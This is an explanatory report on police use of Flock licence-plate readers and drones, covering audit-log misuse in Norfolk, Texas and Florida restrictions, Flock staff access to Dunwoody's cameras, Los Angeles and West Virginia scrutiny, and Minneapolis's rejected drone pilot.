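Norfolk's log is the best argument for involving a judge. Soyfer and Frommer write that nobody in the department looked at the audit files until May 2025, by which time officers had run more than 230,000 searches. The three most common reasons, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly 75,000 of those searches. One officer repeatedly entered "protestor identification", and another typed "la la la la". Crow's Nest's *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026) summarises a Virginian-Pilot report that also found a search for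 a stolen pet. An officer could not have obtained a warrant with any of these entries. State law now requires a case or call number, but the department admitted that it does not check whether the numbers are real.

The rulings have not settled the local argument either. In October 2026 opponents rallied to press the city to cancel its contract, according to the headline of WHRO's *Anti-Flock camera group rallies to push Norfolk to cancel contract* (2026). The council can cancel the contract without waiting for the Fourth Circuit.

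### From Baltimore's planes to a drone on a call

The Baltimore decision concerned aircraft, but much of its reasoning does not apply to a drone sent to an emergency call. The majority objected to a record of everyone's movements across a city, which police could consult weeks later. It accepted that an officer may watch a house or follow someone for a time. A drone that flies to a parking lot, films a man trying car doors and returns to its dock is more like that officer than the Baltimore planes, because police send it to one place for a reason they already have.

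Storing drone video brings the comparison closer. A department that answers 20 calls a day with 15-minute flights would record five hours of video a day, and after 30 days it would have video from 600 flights over many neighbourhoods. Each flight shows only a few blocks, so this is still far from 12 hours a day over 90 percent of a city. But if software reads every plate along the way, the legal question is the same as in Norfolk, and a ruling that scattered sightings can add up to a search would apply to those records too. Such a ruling would have little effect on a department that deleted all video except that of the incident.

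Older Supreme Court cases address what police may see of a home from the air. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), officers flew a plane at 1,000 feet over a fenced backyard and spotted marijuana with the naked eye. The Court ruled that this was not a search, because anyone flying there could have looked down. It reached the same result in *Florida v. Riley* (1989), after an officer in a helicopter at 400 feet saw marijuana through gaps in a greenhouse roof. No opinion in *Riley* won a majority, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's deciding vote depended on whether the public commonly flew at that height.

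These cases give police a strong argument that a drone may pass over backyards on its way to a call. O'Connor's test may help them more as hobby drones become common, since a homeowner can hardly claim that nobody flies overhead. But few neighbours can fly a drone with a powerful zoom lens across a city, as police can under a federal waiver.

The type of camera can also affect whether police need a warrant. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Court allowed the government to photograph an industrial plant from the air with a precise mapping camera, but suggested that satellite technology might require a warrant. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it held that police searched a house when they measured its heat from the street with a thermal imager, a device the public did not generally use. Under these cases, police could probably use a drone's infrared camera without a warrant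 to find a man hiding in a dark field, but pointing it at a bedroom wall would raise the same issue as in *Kyllo*.

An emergency that endangered someone inside could justify even that, but a complaint about loud music could not. Some departments send drones to both kinds of call.

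## Texas and Florida, where local opposition led to state restrictions

The Norfolk drivers are still waiting for a court to rule, but opponents of plate readers in Texas and Florida have already won restrictions from their Republican governors, who acted four days apart at the end of August 2026. The Texas campaign started more than a year earlier in Austin, the state capital and a Democratic stronghold.

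Austin police began a $114,000 plate-reader pilot with Flock in 2024, and by June 2025 the city was considering a longer contract. Police then had nearly 500 readers, 40 of them fixed. City auditors credited the readers with 165 arrests but found that outside agencies, including immigration enforcement, could still get the data despite safeguards the city had added in 2023, according to The Daily Texan's *Austin to end license plate data collection program following audit, community pushback* (2025). EFF reported that officers had also failed to properly document more than a fifth of their searches.

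More than 30 community groups formed a coalition against the contract, and over a dozen people questioned the programme at a council work session on 3 June. Council member Mike Siegel told a press conference the next day that the contract itself put residents' data at risk and that the city could not rely on Flock's "verbal assurances", according to Community Impact's *Austin to halt police license plate reader program after public pushback* (2025). In The Austin Chronicle's *Austin Rejects Mass Surveillance Amid Mass Deportations*, he argued that data is secure only if nobody collects it. Police leaders replied that the readers had helped them solve serious crimes and recover stolen vehicles.

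The city manager withdrew the extension from the agenda before the council could vote, and the contract lapsed on 1 July. The expiry date helped the opponents because police needed a council vote to keep the cameras. Kevin Welch, who runs the local digital-rights group EFF-Austin, warned that the city still had plate readers from Axon and that the council might bring the others back.

Nearby governments made different choices. San Marcos voted the same June to let its Flock contract lapse that December, and Hays County terminated its own in October, while Round Rock expanded its programme. Explaining Hays County's decision, County Judge Ruben Becerra, who leads its government, said, "What's changed is the federal government," in the San Marcos Daily Record's *Flock cameras raise questions about data privacy*. The sheriff's office had said that ICE had no direct access to the county's data,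 but The University Star reported that ICE could get the data through its partnership with the state police, the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS).

### The search in Johnson County

A few days before the Austin debate, 404 Media reported a search that became the campaign's best-known example. On 9 May 2025, an officer in Johnson County, south of Fort Worth, searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country for a woman and entered her abortion as the reason. The search included cameras in states where abortion is legal. Mountain View's police chief had promised his city in 2024 that nobody would use its data for this purpose.

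Sheriff Adam King said the woman had ended the pregnancy herself and that her family feared she would bleed to death. He said his deputies only wanted to find her and get her help. Flock gave the same account, describing her as a missing person and calling the coverage misleading.

Court records that emerged that October contradict them. In a sworn affidavit, the lead detective described a death investigation of the fetus, which deputies had opened after the woman's partner reported the abortion. The deputies collected evidence about the abortion and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. The prosecutors said Texas law did not allow it.

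Both accounts could be partly true, since deputies can worry about a woman's health and investigate her at the same time. But neither King nor Flock had told the public about the investigation.

### How residents gathered evidence

Flock doesn't publish the locations of its cameras, so residents started to map them. Volunteers report cameras to DeFlock's website, which listed about 13,000 Flock cameras in Texas by August 2026. In December 2023, a company spokesperson had told state officials there were about 7,500. Local groups formed around the map. Hannah Foust founded one in Carrollton, a Dallas suburb, after noticing a camera on her children's route to school and another at the recreation centre where she votes.

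Another site, HaveIBeenFlocked, lets drivers check whether their plates appear in audit logs that police departments have released. The Texas Tribune's *Flock license plate cameras are surging in Texas* (2026) attributes the site to the watchdog group Footnote4a, which also pointed out that officers can put a vehicle on a shareable custom hot list without tying it to any crime. One drawback of the site is that other people can also use the logs to learn that a driver was searched for.

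In Pflugerville, just north of Austin, resident Sam Aly filed a state public-records request and learned that 459 outside agencies had searched the city's cameras 1,597,918 times between 16 February and 15 August 2026. The city's own police had run 5,078 searches. City officials had earlier assured residents that nationwide sharing was off, according to *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026). The city manager had staff cover the lenses and shut the system down, and on 25 August the council voted unanimously to end the camera contract.

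As in Mountain View, the total is a poor measure of how often anyone was looking for a local driver. The officials' assurance may have been accurate. The Texas Tribune analysed a month of searches of the state police's cameras, which were open to national lookups, and found 3,075 agencies, only 396 of them in Texas. Pflugerville's count of 459 over six months suggests that the city had blocked agencies from other states but left its cameras open to the rest of Texas. If so, the assurance was true but addressed a narrower question than the one residents cared about.

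In mid-August 2026, hundreds of people protested in Atlanta outside Flock's annual conference. Late that month, Christopher Rivera of the Texas Civil Rights Project testified to local politicians that they had promised protections against abuse and that residents still had none, The Record reported.

The Texas Tribune photographed wrecked cameras beside a highway near Angleton and on a busy street in Houston, and reported that people had cut down or vandalised others in protest. Residents did the same around Atlanta. Flock's chief executive had compared DeFlock to terrorists, but later apologised. DeFlock's work is mapping cameras on public roads and campaigning, which is very different from destroying cameras.

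### The insurance fee

In 2023 the Texas legislature unanimously added $1 a year to the cost of car insurance to fight the theft of catalytic converters, the exhaust parts that thieves sell for their precious metals. The money went to a small state agency, the Motor Vehicle Crime Prevention Authority. The governor appoints most of its board. The agency asked police how to spend the money, and they favored plate readers over overtime or training by a wide margin.

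The Texas Tribune found that the agency had since spent at least $30 million on at least 3,200 Flock cameras, about a quarter of the cameras on DeFlock's Texas map. Roughly 2,000 went to local departments through grants, and almost 1,200 were for the state police under a $15.9 million contract. Reporters compiled the total from the records of 101 city councils and county commissions. The true figure is probably higher because 124 grants lack clear documentation.

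The bill's Democratic author, Senator Carol Alvarado, said she had not had cameras in mind. Representative Brian Harrison, a Republican who voted for it, said he would not have done so had he known. The agency says the cameras serve the law's purpose. Its chair, Laredo police chief Miguel Rodriguez, said a vehicle is often the only lead in converter thefts. The agency reported that police searched plate data 62,000 times in 2025 and cleared about 1,660 converter cases, but its report does not show how many of those cases needed the cameras.

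At an April meeting, Rodriguez also suggested putting the state police's cameras on state land beside the roads in jurisdictions that did not want them, adding that "there's nothing that they can tell us". A city such as Austin could therefore end its own contract and still have Flock cameras on its highways.

### A week in August

Governor Greg Abbott faced pressure from several sources. On 24 August 2026 a grand jury indicted a police officer in Lufkin, in east Texas, on 100 counts of misusing official information, for allegedly using Flock cameras to follow 11 people for more than a year. At least six other Texas agencies had announced investigations, suspensions or charges that month. Abbott's Democratic opponent in the November election, state representative Gina Hinojosa, released an advertisement blaming him for "warrantless surveillance". The Texas Tribune then asked his office about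 the insurance money.

On the night of 27 August, before the newspaper published, Abbott ordered state agencies to stop funding Flock cameras. The next morning he described a "crackdown" to the conservative radio host Glenn Beck and cited the Lufkin case, The Texas Tribune reported. His reasons are not publicly known, but Rick Bailey, a commissioner in Johnson County, attributed the order to fear of upsetting voters.

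In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis told reporters on 26 August that plate readers were "out of control". Prosecutors there charged a Haines City officer who had allegedly looked up his estranged wife's car more than 700 times, and a Sarasota officer over more than 350 searches. DeSantis also said that only legislation could deal with the problem, according to News From The States (2026). But on 31 August his transportation department ordered police to remove their plate readers from state highways.

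### The conservative case and its allies

The Republican critics object first to the government knowing where people go. DeSantis said that if a Floridian wants to drive to Buc-ee's, a petrol station chain, it is "none of the government's damn business". He objects even though he concedes that every sheriff in the state could probably name cases in which the readers had worked. He also distrusts the companies. In WSVN's *FDOT orders removal of Flock cameras from state highways*, he said nobody is watching them, although they say they will not misuse the data.

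Texas Republicans also raise the question of who has authority. Representative Mitch Little said people in Lewisville, his district, have a reasonable expectation of privacy from police in Pampa, a small Panhandle town, who can nevertheless search their movements. Harrison, who filed bills in 2023 and 2025 to require a warrant for plate data, objected that officials had spent the insurance fee on something legislators never approved.

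Civil-liberties groups have made many of the same arguments for years. EFF's *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (2026) welcomed both measures and called for an end to collecting location data on drivers who are not suspected of anything. Little and Harrison, who both intend to file bills banning the devices, now hold nearly the same position.

Immigrant-rights campaigners worry instead about what one particular agency will do with the data. Becerra thinks the cameras became dangerous when the federal government changed. The state police's logs give that fear some support. In June 2026, 111 of 615,000 searches listed immigration enforcement or an immigration agency among the reasons, and that counts only searches where the officer wrote the reason down.

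The coalition could split over immigration enforcement. DeSantis's state government had earlier approved millions of dollars for plate readers through immigration-enforcement grants, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis bans license plate readers on state roads*. His examples of misuse concern ordinary drivers. The division does not follow party lines exactly, because Hinojosa said she could accept state police cameras along the border for border security. A law that required warrants but exempted immigration enforcement might satisfy many of the Republicans without helping the families who spoke in Austin.

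Cancelling a contract avoids that argument, which helps to explain why places with opposite politics did it on the same day. On 26 August Tempe, a Democratic-leaning city in Arizona, turned off its Flock cameras. Three hours later Cave Creek, a Republican-leaning town nearby, ended its programme. Tempe's monthly audits had found no misuse, but its mayor judged the risk too great. *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Cave Creek's officials concluded they could not protect residents' data once other agencies could search it, and that someone had stolen one of the town's cameras. In Washington that day, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of Flock, and the left-wing independent Bernie Sanders promised a bill against it.

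Many conservatives still defend the cameras. In May 2026 the council of Bandera, a small town northwest of San Antonio, voted 3-2 to terminate its Flock Safety contract, which a state grant would have helped pay for. Jeff Flowers, who voted to keep the contract, responded with a satirical proposal to ban smartphones and doorbell cameras as well. The Bandera Bulletin printed it in full in *Council votes to terminate Flock Safety contract* (2026). Flowers said his own camera had filmed thieves who arrived in a stolen car, and that a plate reader at the town limits would have flagged the car before they reached his driveway. His example is a fair argument for checking plates against a hot list, but a weaker one for keeping a record of every other car, since flagging the stolen car would not have required those records.

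In Florida, Sheriff Grady Judd of Polk County called Flock's cameras "the single best tool to keep people safe" and less invasive than body cameras, which film people's faces and the insides of their homes. But a body camera records the people an officer meets, while a plate reader records everyone who drives past. Judd agreed with critics that state law should require audits and protect privacy.

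### What each state forbids

The two measures rely on different powers. Abbott controls what state agencies spend, while Florida's transportation department controls the land beside state highways. Florida Senate's *Automated license plate recognition systems* (2024), the text of the relevant statute, allows police to put readers on that land only at the department's discretion and requires them to remove a reader, at their own expense, within 30 days of being told to. The department therefore needed no new law to take down cameras that cities wanted. Rodriguez, by contrast, had hoped to use Texas's control of its roadsides to put up cameras that cities had refused.

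| | Texas | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Governor's order, 27 August 2026 | Transportation department memorandum, 31 August 2026 |
| What it forbids | State spending on Flock cameras, including grants to local police | Local police plate readers of any brand beside state highways |
| Time limit | No announced end date | Removal by 30 September; no new permits |
| Cameras concerned | At least 2,000 local ones that relied on grants | About 700 |
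| What it leaves alone | Existing state police cameras, and any that city, county, federal or private money pays for | Readers on city and county roads and on private property |
| Limits on searching, sharing or keeping data | None | None |

DeFlock had mapped 7,169 readers in Florida, so the ban covered about one in ten of them. Police may still use the technology elsewhere, according to The Capitolist's *FDOT Revokes Permits for License Plate Readers on State Highways* (2026).

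Many Florida sheriffs went further than the order required and stopped using plate readers altogether. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, did so the same day, saying it was his job to listen to residents' concerns, according to the Sheriff's Office's *JSO Discontinues Use of License Plate Readers* (2026). Miami-Dade's sheriff also announced a shutdown, though she said the readers had helped catch murderers and find missing people. Tampa removed only its 17 readers on state roads, and Judd kept his on other roads.

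These decisions may not last. *Flock cameras are being shelved across Florida* (Wood, 2026) reports that several agencies are discussing using the cameras again once the legislature has written rules. DeSantis leaves office in January 2027, and his successor's transportation department could issue permits again. Edward Longe of the James Madison Institute, a conservative Florida think tank, makes this point in *It Doesn't Stop With Flock* (2026). He thinks the problem is how governments handle the data, and wants the 2027 legislature to require warrants, shorter retention and a record of every search. His proposals would have addressed the Haines City case more directly than the highway ban does, since an officer could also use cameras on county roads to stalk his wife.

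In Texas, the order shut down fewer cameras than early headlines suggested. El Paso said it would stop using its 150 cameras, all funded by state grants. Dallas announced that it would cancel 321 on 15 September. Flock then offered to suspend some customers' payments for 90 days, and Dallas kept more than 300 running (Runnels, 2026, *Flock is keeping state-funded cameras on in Texas*). Addison, New Braunfels and Johnson County, whose sheriff's office had run the abortion search, also accepted the offer. Harris County, which includes Houston, had renewed its contract for 480 cameras in May and did not have to decide again until June 2027.

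The state police paused new installations but kept their existing cameras, at least 940, running. In July the department had said that only the 206 agencies with signed agreements could use its plate data. After The Texas Tribune asked why more than 2,800 other agencies had searched the data, the department said on 3 September that it would end their access. It said those agencies had only been able to look up complete plate numbers. Almost half of June's searches had come from outside Texas, so this step probably cut outside access to data on Texans' movements more than Abbott's order did.

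Bailey told his fellow commissioners in September that it would be premature to turn off Johnson County's cameras so close to the election. Some local officials expected Abbott to restore state funding after the election, but The Texas Tribune reported that he lost. Flock's 90 days should run out in December, and a new governor will take over the funding decision in January. Hinojosa said during the campaign that the state police should take their cameras down.

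## Dunwoody, Georgia, and the vendor's access to city cameras

Dunwoody, a suburb of 51,000 people twelve miles from Atlanta, has used Flock's cameras since 2019. In April 2026, four months before the Texas and Florida orders, its council voted unanimously to keep them. Days earlier, a resident had shown the council that Flock's sales staff had opened live feeds from cameras inside a Jewish community centre through the city's system.

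### What the log recorded

The resident, Jason Hunyar, filed dozens of public-records requests about Flock and obtained a log of activity in the city's system from January 2025 to mid-March 2026. The system also covers cameras that businesses and other organisations connect to the police department's crime centre. The Marcus Jewish Community Center of Atlanta, which is in Dunwoody, had connected its cameras.

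Hunyar reports in *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?* that on 23 July 2025 a Flock business development manager opened four of the centre's cameras in under a minute, ending with one labelled "Main Pool Right", and that on 30 September a Flock vice president opened only one camera that day, the one in the centre's gymnastics room. He also reports that the vice president had viewed live or recorded footage from Dunwoody 185 times since the start of 2025.

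The log records when someone opens a live feed but not when they close it. Residents were alarmed that the manager opened nothing else for three and a half hours after opening the pool camera. But the entries would look the same if he had shown the pool to a customer for ten seconds and closed his laptop.

Mayor Lynn Deutsch told the council that Flock's sales team had been demonstrating its 911 software to another police agency. Dunwoody's earlier agreement allowed the company to use the city's cameras for demonstrations, according to Axios' *After delays and security concerns, Dunwoody approves Flock agreement* (2026). Flock called the arrangement its "demo partner program" and said participating cities had authorised selected employees to show new products. Yet 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room* pointed out that Flock's website promised customers,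 "Flock will not share, sell, or access your data". That promise was untrue for cities in the programme, whose cameras Flock could use for demonstrations.

It is less clear whether the community centre had agreed to any of this. Flock wrote that police can use private cameras only if the owner allows it "for crime-solving and security purposes", which do not include sales pitches. The centre did not respond to the Atlanta Community Press Collective's questions for *Dunwoody approves Flock contract after delays over security and privacy concerns* (2026). Its cameras were labelled "Do Not Share" in the city's system, but Dunwoody police had given outside police agencies access to them until Hunyar noticed in January 2026.

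Flock apologised to the centre and agreed to stop using Dunwoody for demonstrations. It also said it would train employees to hold them in more public places, such as retail parking lots. It denied that anyone was "spying on children" and complained that people online were calling its employees predators for doing their jobs with the city's permission. The log does not support such an accusation, but residents could still object that Flock had shown a children's gymnastics room to a potential customer.

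Many more of the views that Hunyar lists came from other users, including police and public safety staff, some of whom clicked through camera feeds of the centre's pools and fitness rooms. A ban on sales demonstrations does not prevent these views.

Hunyar asked the city to cancel the contract, switch off the devices, commission an independent audit and hold a public town hall. Of the 15 people who spoke at the April meeting, 13 opposed Flock. One read a statement from her son, a college student, urging owners of private cameras to stop sharing them with police. He said police could instead ask for footage after a crime, with a warrant.

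### Why the council kept the system

Deutsch's case rested on shoplifting. Dunwoody has three million square feet of shops, and she said 85 percent of its crime happens in the commercial core. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*, Lee's article for a network of mayors, quotes her as saying, "It has cost us store closings and hundreds of jobs." She also said that Flock had reduced the crime rate, but her figures don't show how much crime the cameras prevent. Research on that question is mixed and needs separate treatment.

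Police Chief Mike Carlson called the technology a game-changer for finding suspects and said every surrounding jurisdiction had plate readers, which lets officers follow a car across city and county lines. Police had also tested the 911 software for several months. It translates calls in other languages and lets crime centre staff listen live so they can send officers sooner. Former mayor Denis Shortal, the only member of the public to speak for the contract, said police regularly caught people driving through the city and that Flock was "a good system in principle".

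By then the city had about 80 plate readers, 30 live cameras that can zoom, 130 traffic cameras and hundreds of connected private cameras, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Are we being watched?* (2026). Leaving Flock would therefore have meant rebuilding the crime centre as well as taking down plate readers. Deutsch said the city never considered leaving. On 13 April the council approved $15,000 for the 911 software and $200,000 for the drone programme, including a second drone.

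### The conditions in the new agreement

The council had deferred the 911 contract in February and again in March. At the first meeting its members questioned a Flock representative and police for more than an hour about security and about recent changes to the company's terms, according to the Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody City Council votes to defer Flock contract over data use concerns* (2026). City staff then realised that Dunwoody's various contracts with Flock had conflicting terms. The city's lawyers replaced them with a single master agreement, which governs every Flock product the city buys:

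- Flock may not train its software on Dunwoody's data or use the city's cameras for demonstrations.
- It must tell the city about security breaches.
- The terms and privacy policy on Flock's website at the time of signing stay in force for Dunwoody, even if the company later rewrites them.
- The city manager must approve new technology, and the council must approve any change to the agreement in writing.
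- City leaders decide whether federal agencies receive any data, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Dunwoody sets 'guardrails' for Flock surveillance cameras use*.

The third condition is probably the most useful, because when a city's contract refers to terms on a company's website, the city's rights can change without anyone at city hall signing anything. The fourth is meant to stop police from adopting a new feature on their own. Hunyar told the council that Dunwoody already had Flock Nova but had no contract for it. Nova is the product for combining data that San Diego police had signed up for without a review.

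The agreement left other problems to policies the city had yet to write. Deutsch said some of these problems were about "how we're using Flock" rather than about the company. For example, Dunwoody had been sharing plate data with more than 1,800 agencies, and it reduced that number before the vote by changing its own settings. Council member Joe Seconder proposed yearly independent audits of the city's cybersecurity, as well as independent audits of its policies.

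Resident Jacob Robinson, who investigates fraud, asked the council what it would do when Flock broke the agreement. Earlier in the meeting, city attorney Ken Bernard had conceded that the agreement was not perfect but called it "much better than where we were", according to Rough Draft Atlanta (2026).

Lee's article described the city as still using Flock in July 2026, and it apparently still was at the end of the year. The council must approve funding for the agreement each year, which gives it a regular chance to leave. It passed its $64 million budget for 2027 by 6-1 amid debate over AI surveillance, according to *Dunwoody City Council passes 2027 budget amid citizen AI concerns* (Cobbs, 2026). The debate also concerned the location of trails, so the one vote against was not necessarily a vote against Flock.

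### Who can enter the city's system

Flock runs the software Dunwoody relies on and hosts the data. The company can also enter the city's account, so the city's control depends partly on which Flock employees have logins and what they can change.

Hunyar says Flock employees, from onboarding specialists to vice presidents, held the highest level of access. He counted more than 414 actions by them since the start of 2025, including creating users, turning off multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone) for some accounts, and keeping some users' searches out of audit reports. Two of the users they created were missing from the account list the city gave him.

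Some of this access may be routine, since someone has to set up accounts for a new customer, and Flock says its engineers enter accounts with permission to fix faults. But no one outside the company can tell a repair from an intrusion unless the log includes a reason, and a city can't tell who has been in its system unless it can match every account to a person.

Flock replied that it is more transparent than its competitors because it keeps such logs. It has a point, since Hunyar could not have made his discovery without them, and they are an improvement on Mountain View, where the company had no record of who changed the sharing settings. But Hunyar told the council that the city wanted $5.4 million to produce records of who had searched for residents in 2025 and why, according to van Pelt's *Transcript for Dunwoody, GA, Council Meeting (2026-04-13)*.

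### Exposed cameras and weak logins

People without a login have also seen Flock's video. Late in 2025, 404 Media reported that it could watch live feeds from Flock's Condor cameras, which pan, tilt and zoom. Dunwoody council member Catherine Lautenbacher said she had seen one stream of people on a walking path in neighbouring Brookhaven. Flock's chief communications officer, Joshua Thomas, told the AJC that about 60 cameras had "misconfigured sim cards" and that the company fixed them immediately.

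He attributes the exposure to an installation mistake, which is more reassuring than a design flaw and easier to fix. His explanation also implies that the cities were relying on Flock to configure each camera properly and had apparently not checked.

Independent researchers also demonstrated flaws in the devices themselves. One critic, the YouTuber Benn Jordan, showed Dunwoody's leaders how he had broken into the camera system, which helped delay the vote. He advised cities to get an independent security audit before hiring a surveillance company. That March, Flock's chief information security officer, Chris Castaldo, responded to the security concerns with a blog post about how the company protects plate data. A resident who works in cybersecurity told the council that the latest outside audit report she could find on Flock's website was from 2023, though the company had hired a firm to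 do another.

In November 2025 Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, both Democrats, asked for a federal investigation and accused Flock of "negligently handling Americans' personal data" (Belanger, 2025, *Flock haters cross political divides to remove error-prone cameras*). *Dunwoody Puts Flock Cameras on a Short Leash After Privacy Uproar* (Hoodline, 2026) reported that a technology audit presented to Dunwoody's leaders later found that multi-factor authentication was not mandatory.

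A weak login may well be a bigger risk than a hacked camera, because an intruder with an officer's password can search every network open to that officer instead of seeing a single street. When Dunwoody shared its data with 1,800 agencies, a password stolen from any of them could have let an intruder search that data, however careful Dunwoody's own officers were.

### Los Angeles and the ownership clause

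Flock tells customers that they own their data, but ownership alone doesn't determine what the company may do with it. According to City of Berkeley documents, the city's police oversight board objected to two clauses in Flock's contract. One gives Flock a permanent licence to use anonymised data. The other lets the contract pass, without the city's consent, to a company that buys Flock. A city could therefore own its records and cancel its contract but have no say over the anonymised copies, which might still identify a car by its vehicle fingerprint.

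The Los Angeles Police Department made the ownership terms a condition of staying with Flock. It had signed a three-year agreement in 2023 for 138 pole-mounted cameras. In March 2026 Jeff Skobin, a member of the civilian Police Commission, asked how Flock stored and shared the data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD's relationship with Flock Safety under scrutiny from oversight body* (2026). In May a city council motion warned that broad data sharing could expose immigrants to harm (City of Los Angeles, 2026).

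The department let the agreement expire on 11 July. The Record reported that the department objected to terms giving Flock ownership of the data, while CALÓ News quoted its complaint of "a lack of clarity" about ownership, security, sharing and breach notification. The CALÓ News account is easier to reconcile with Flock's standard assurance, but it may be more worrying, because the city had been using the cameras for three years by then.

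Los Angeles police also sought civil penalties against Flock for improper sharing, according to FOX LA's *LAPD suspends Flock Safety surveillance contract over data privacy disagreements*. Such penalties would have answered Robinson's question in Dunwoody. They give the company a reason to check its own settings. With only a promise, the city has to discover a breach itself and then decide whether to cancel a system its police depend on.

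Rogelberg (2026) reported that days after the lapse, Los Angeles officials told the Police Commission they were renegotiating with Flock, so the city was not rejecting plate readers. In early September the two sides still had no deal. The lapse did not affect the readers in police cars, which come from other companies. The commission now requires public input and its own vote before police sign any new plate-reader contract.

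Dunwoody and Los Angeles both continued negotiating with Flock for similar guarantees. Los Angeles let its contract expire during the talks, which gave the company a reason to make concessions. Dunwoody also had some leverage, and one of its lawyers said Flock would have to sign or "there won't be a deal". Dunwoody's council accepted the agreement that Flock was ready to sign.

### West Virginia's lawmakers ask the same questions

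A city negotiating with Flock depends on what the company's representatives tell it, and West Virginia's legislature has spent months testing those answers. *'Not too reassured'* (Coyne, 2026) describes how a joint committee spent more than an hour on 9 August 2026 asking Kevin Kane, Flock's director of government affairs, how the system worked. At the hearing that Douglas and Schulz covered, Delegate Ryan Browning, a Republican, said vague wording in Flock's policy could let the company share data used to target political opponents or gun owners.

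Lawmakers sent written follow-up questions about digital security, accuracy and data sharing. Flock sidestepped most of them, according to *Flock Safety faces scrutiny from lawmakers over dodged questions* (Culvyhouse, 2026). In October, four Republican members of the House committee called the company back, according to *House Republicans summon Flock Safety to hearings in November* (News and Sentinel, 2026).

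Dan Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, had joined Dunwoody's April meeting online to say that Flock was ready to sign. On 9 November he appeared by video before the West Virginia committee and said he wanted to "clarify the record where we can", after some of Kane's answers had been "unsatisfactory" to several members. He did not concede that Kane had misled anyone and said he was confident that his colleague had answered honestly. Delegate Tristan Leavitt replied that Haley's opening statement had not dealt with the questions in the lawmakers' latest letter, and went through them himself.

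Delegate Kayla Young, a Democrat, asked how many customers Flock had in the state. Haley said "a relatively small number" but didn't know the figure. When Young asked how he knew it was small, he estimated 10 or 11 and said he did not want to misstate it, according to *Flock representatives go under legislative spotlight again* (McElhinny, 2026). He also didn't know how many cameras the state had, but promised to find out. His caution is understandable after the August hearing, and a company lawyer doesn't need to memorize such numbers. But lawmakers had called the company back because its earlier answers had not satisfied them, and the committee was already considering statewide rules for the cameras.

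## Minneapolis and St. Paul, where councils stopped drone plans

In July 2026 a tied vote in the Minneapolis council stopped a plan to let police start sending drones ahead of officers. Eight weeks later the council in neighbouring St. Paul, where police were already flying such drones, blocked a request for money to add more.

### The offer to Minneapolis

Minneapolis police have flown drones since 2022 and own 29, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *Minneapolis police drone debate draws packed crowds concerned about privacy*. Officers keep them in squad car trunks and launch one when colleagues at a scene ask for it. In the spring of 2026, council member LaTrisha Vetaw, who represents part of north Minneapolis, proposed sending drones to scenes first. Skydio offered the equipment free for 75 days.

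Stern's *40 Speak Out, Zero in Favor* describes how the trial would have worked. Two drones would be docked at Fire Station 14 and launch only with the approval of the city's 911 director. Dispatchers would watch the live video and tell the officers on their way what to expect. If the video showed that nobody needed police, the officers could go to another call.

Officials were less clear about which calls the drones would answer. Skydio's proposal concentrated on the most urgent ones, such as shootings, weapons calls and car thefts in progress. But at a committee meeting in May, the head of the 911 centre suggested using drones to check whether a badly parked car was still there, and a traffic official mentioned illegal car repairs and snow dumping (Combs, 2026, *Minneapolis Considers Drone Pilot Program in North Minneapolis*). Vetaw had promoted the drones as a response to illegal dumping.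 Sarah Heller, who lives in Vetaw's ward, complained that the city wanted the drones first and would find a purpose for them later. She had a point, since the city can't judge whether a trial has succeeded without first deciding what it is for.

The drone's camera would point at the horizon on the way to a call and begin filming the scene on arrival. Police would keep video that was evidence indefinitely and delete the rest within seven days. A public web page would list each flight and the reason for it.

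Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, police need a warrant to fly a drone unless the flight fits one of 11 permitted uses, such as an emergency that threatens someone's life or the search for a missing person. They must tie every flight to a case number and record which use applies. The law bans weapons on drones and requires a warrant for facial recognition. Courts may not admit evidence that police gathered in violation of these rules.

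Critics objected to the exceptions in the law's ban on police collecting drone data on protests. The ban does not apply if police have a warrant or if the flight falls under one of 11 permitted uses. Those uses include flying over a public event where people face a "heightened risk" and assessing threats before a specific event. Police who expect trouble at a protest could probably cite either use, so the ban is weakest for the protests they are most likely to want to film. Council member Jamison Whiting asked officials what a drone over a public event would be doing if it was not surveilling people.

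Minnesota police have used the public-event exception more often over time, though still rarely. According to Public Record Media, a group that campaigns for open government, they flew drones under it 12 times in 2020, 20 times in 2021 and 47 times in 2022. The totals don't show how many of the events were protests. The Minneapolis trial would not have covered large events, but in May traffic officials had raised the possibility of covering them, according to North News' *Controversial drone pilot program dies after deadlocked city council vote*.

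Critics also objected that police could keep video evidence indefinitely. The state's seven-day limit does not apply to video in an active criminal investigation, and the law sets no deadline for deleting it once the case is over. Footage of a passer-by who walked through the scene of a burglary could therefore stay in police files for years.

### The hearing and the tied vote

The council's public safety committee heard the proposal on 8 July. Residents filled the public seats and an overflow room. Forty people spoke against the drones and nobody spoke for them. Will Reely, who lives in north Minneapolis, asked how the city could offer police such equipment after months of "federal occupation". He was referring to Operation Metro Surge, the previous winter's immigration crackdown, which led to the deaths of two residents, Renee Good and Alex Pretti.

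Vetaw replied that this was not surveillance, because someone has to call 911 before a drone takes off. That requirement would rule out patrols, but it would not protect a person whom a neighbour reports as suspicious, and Skydio's proposal included suspicious-person calls among its high-priority calls. The committee voted unanimously to send the contract to the full council without a recommendation, according to Canizares in *Minneapolis Drone Contract Fails in 6-6 Council Vote*.

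MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council rejects police drone contract with controversial Skydio* reported that residents then sent in 165 pages of written comments, most of them hostile. The comments show how strongly opponents felt, but people who write to a council are not a representative sample of the city. Whiting heard from constituents on both sides, and Reely himself knew neighbours who liked the idea.

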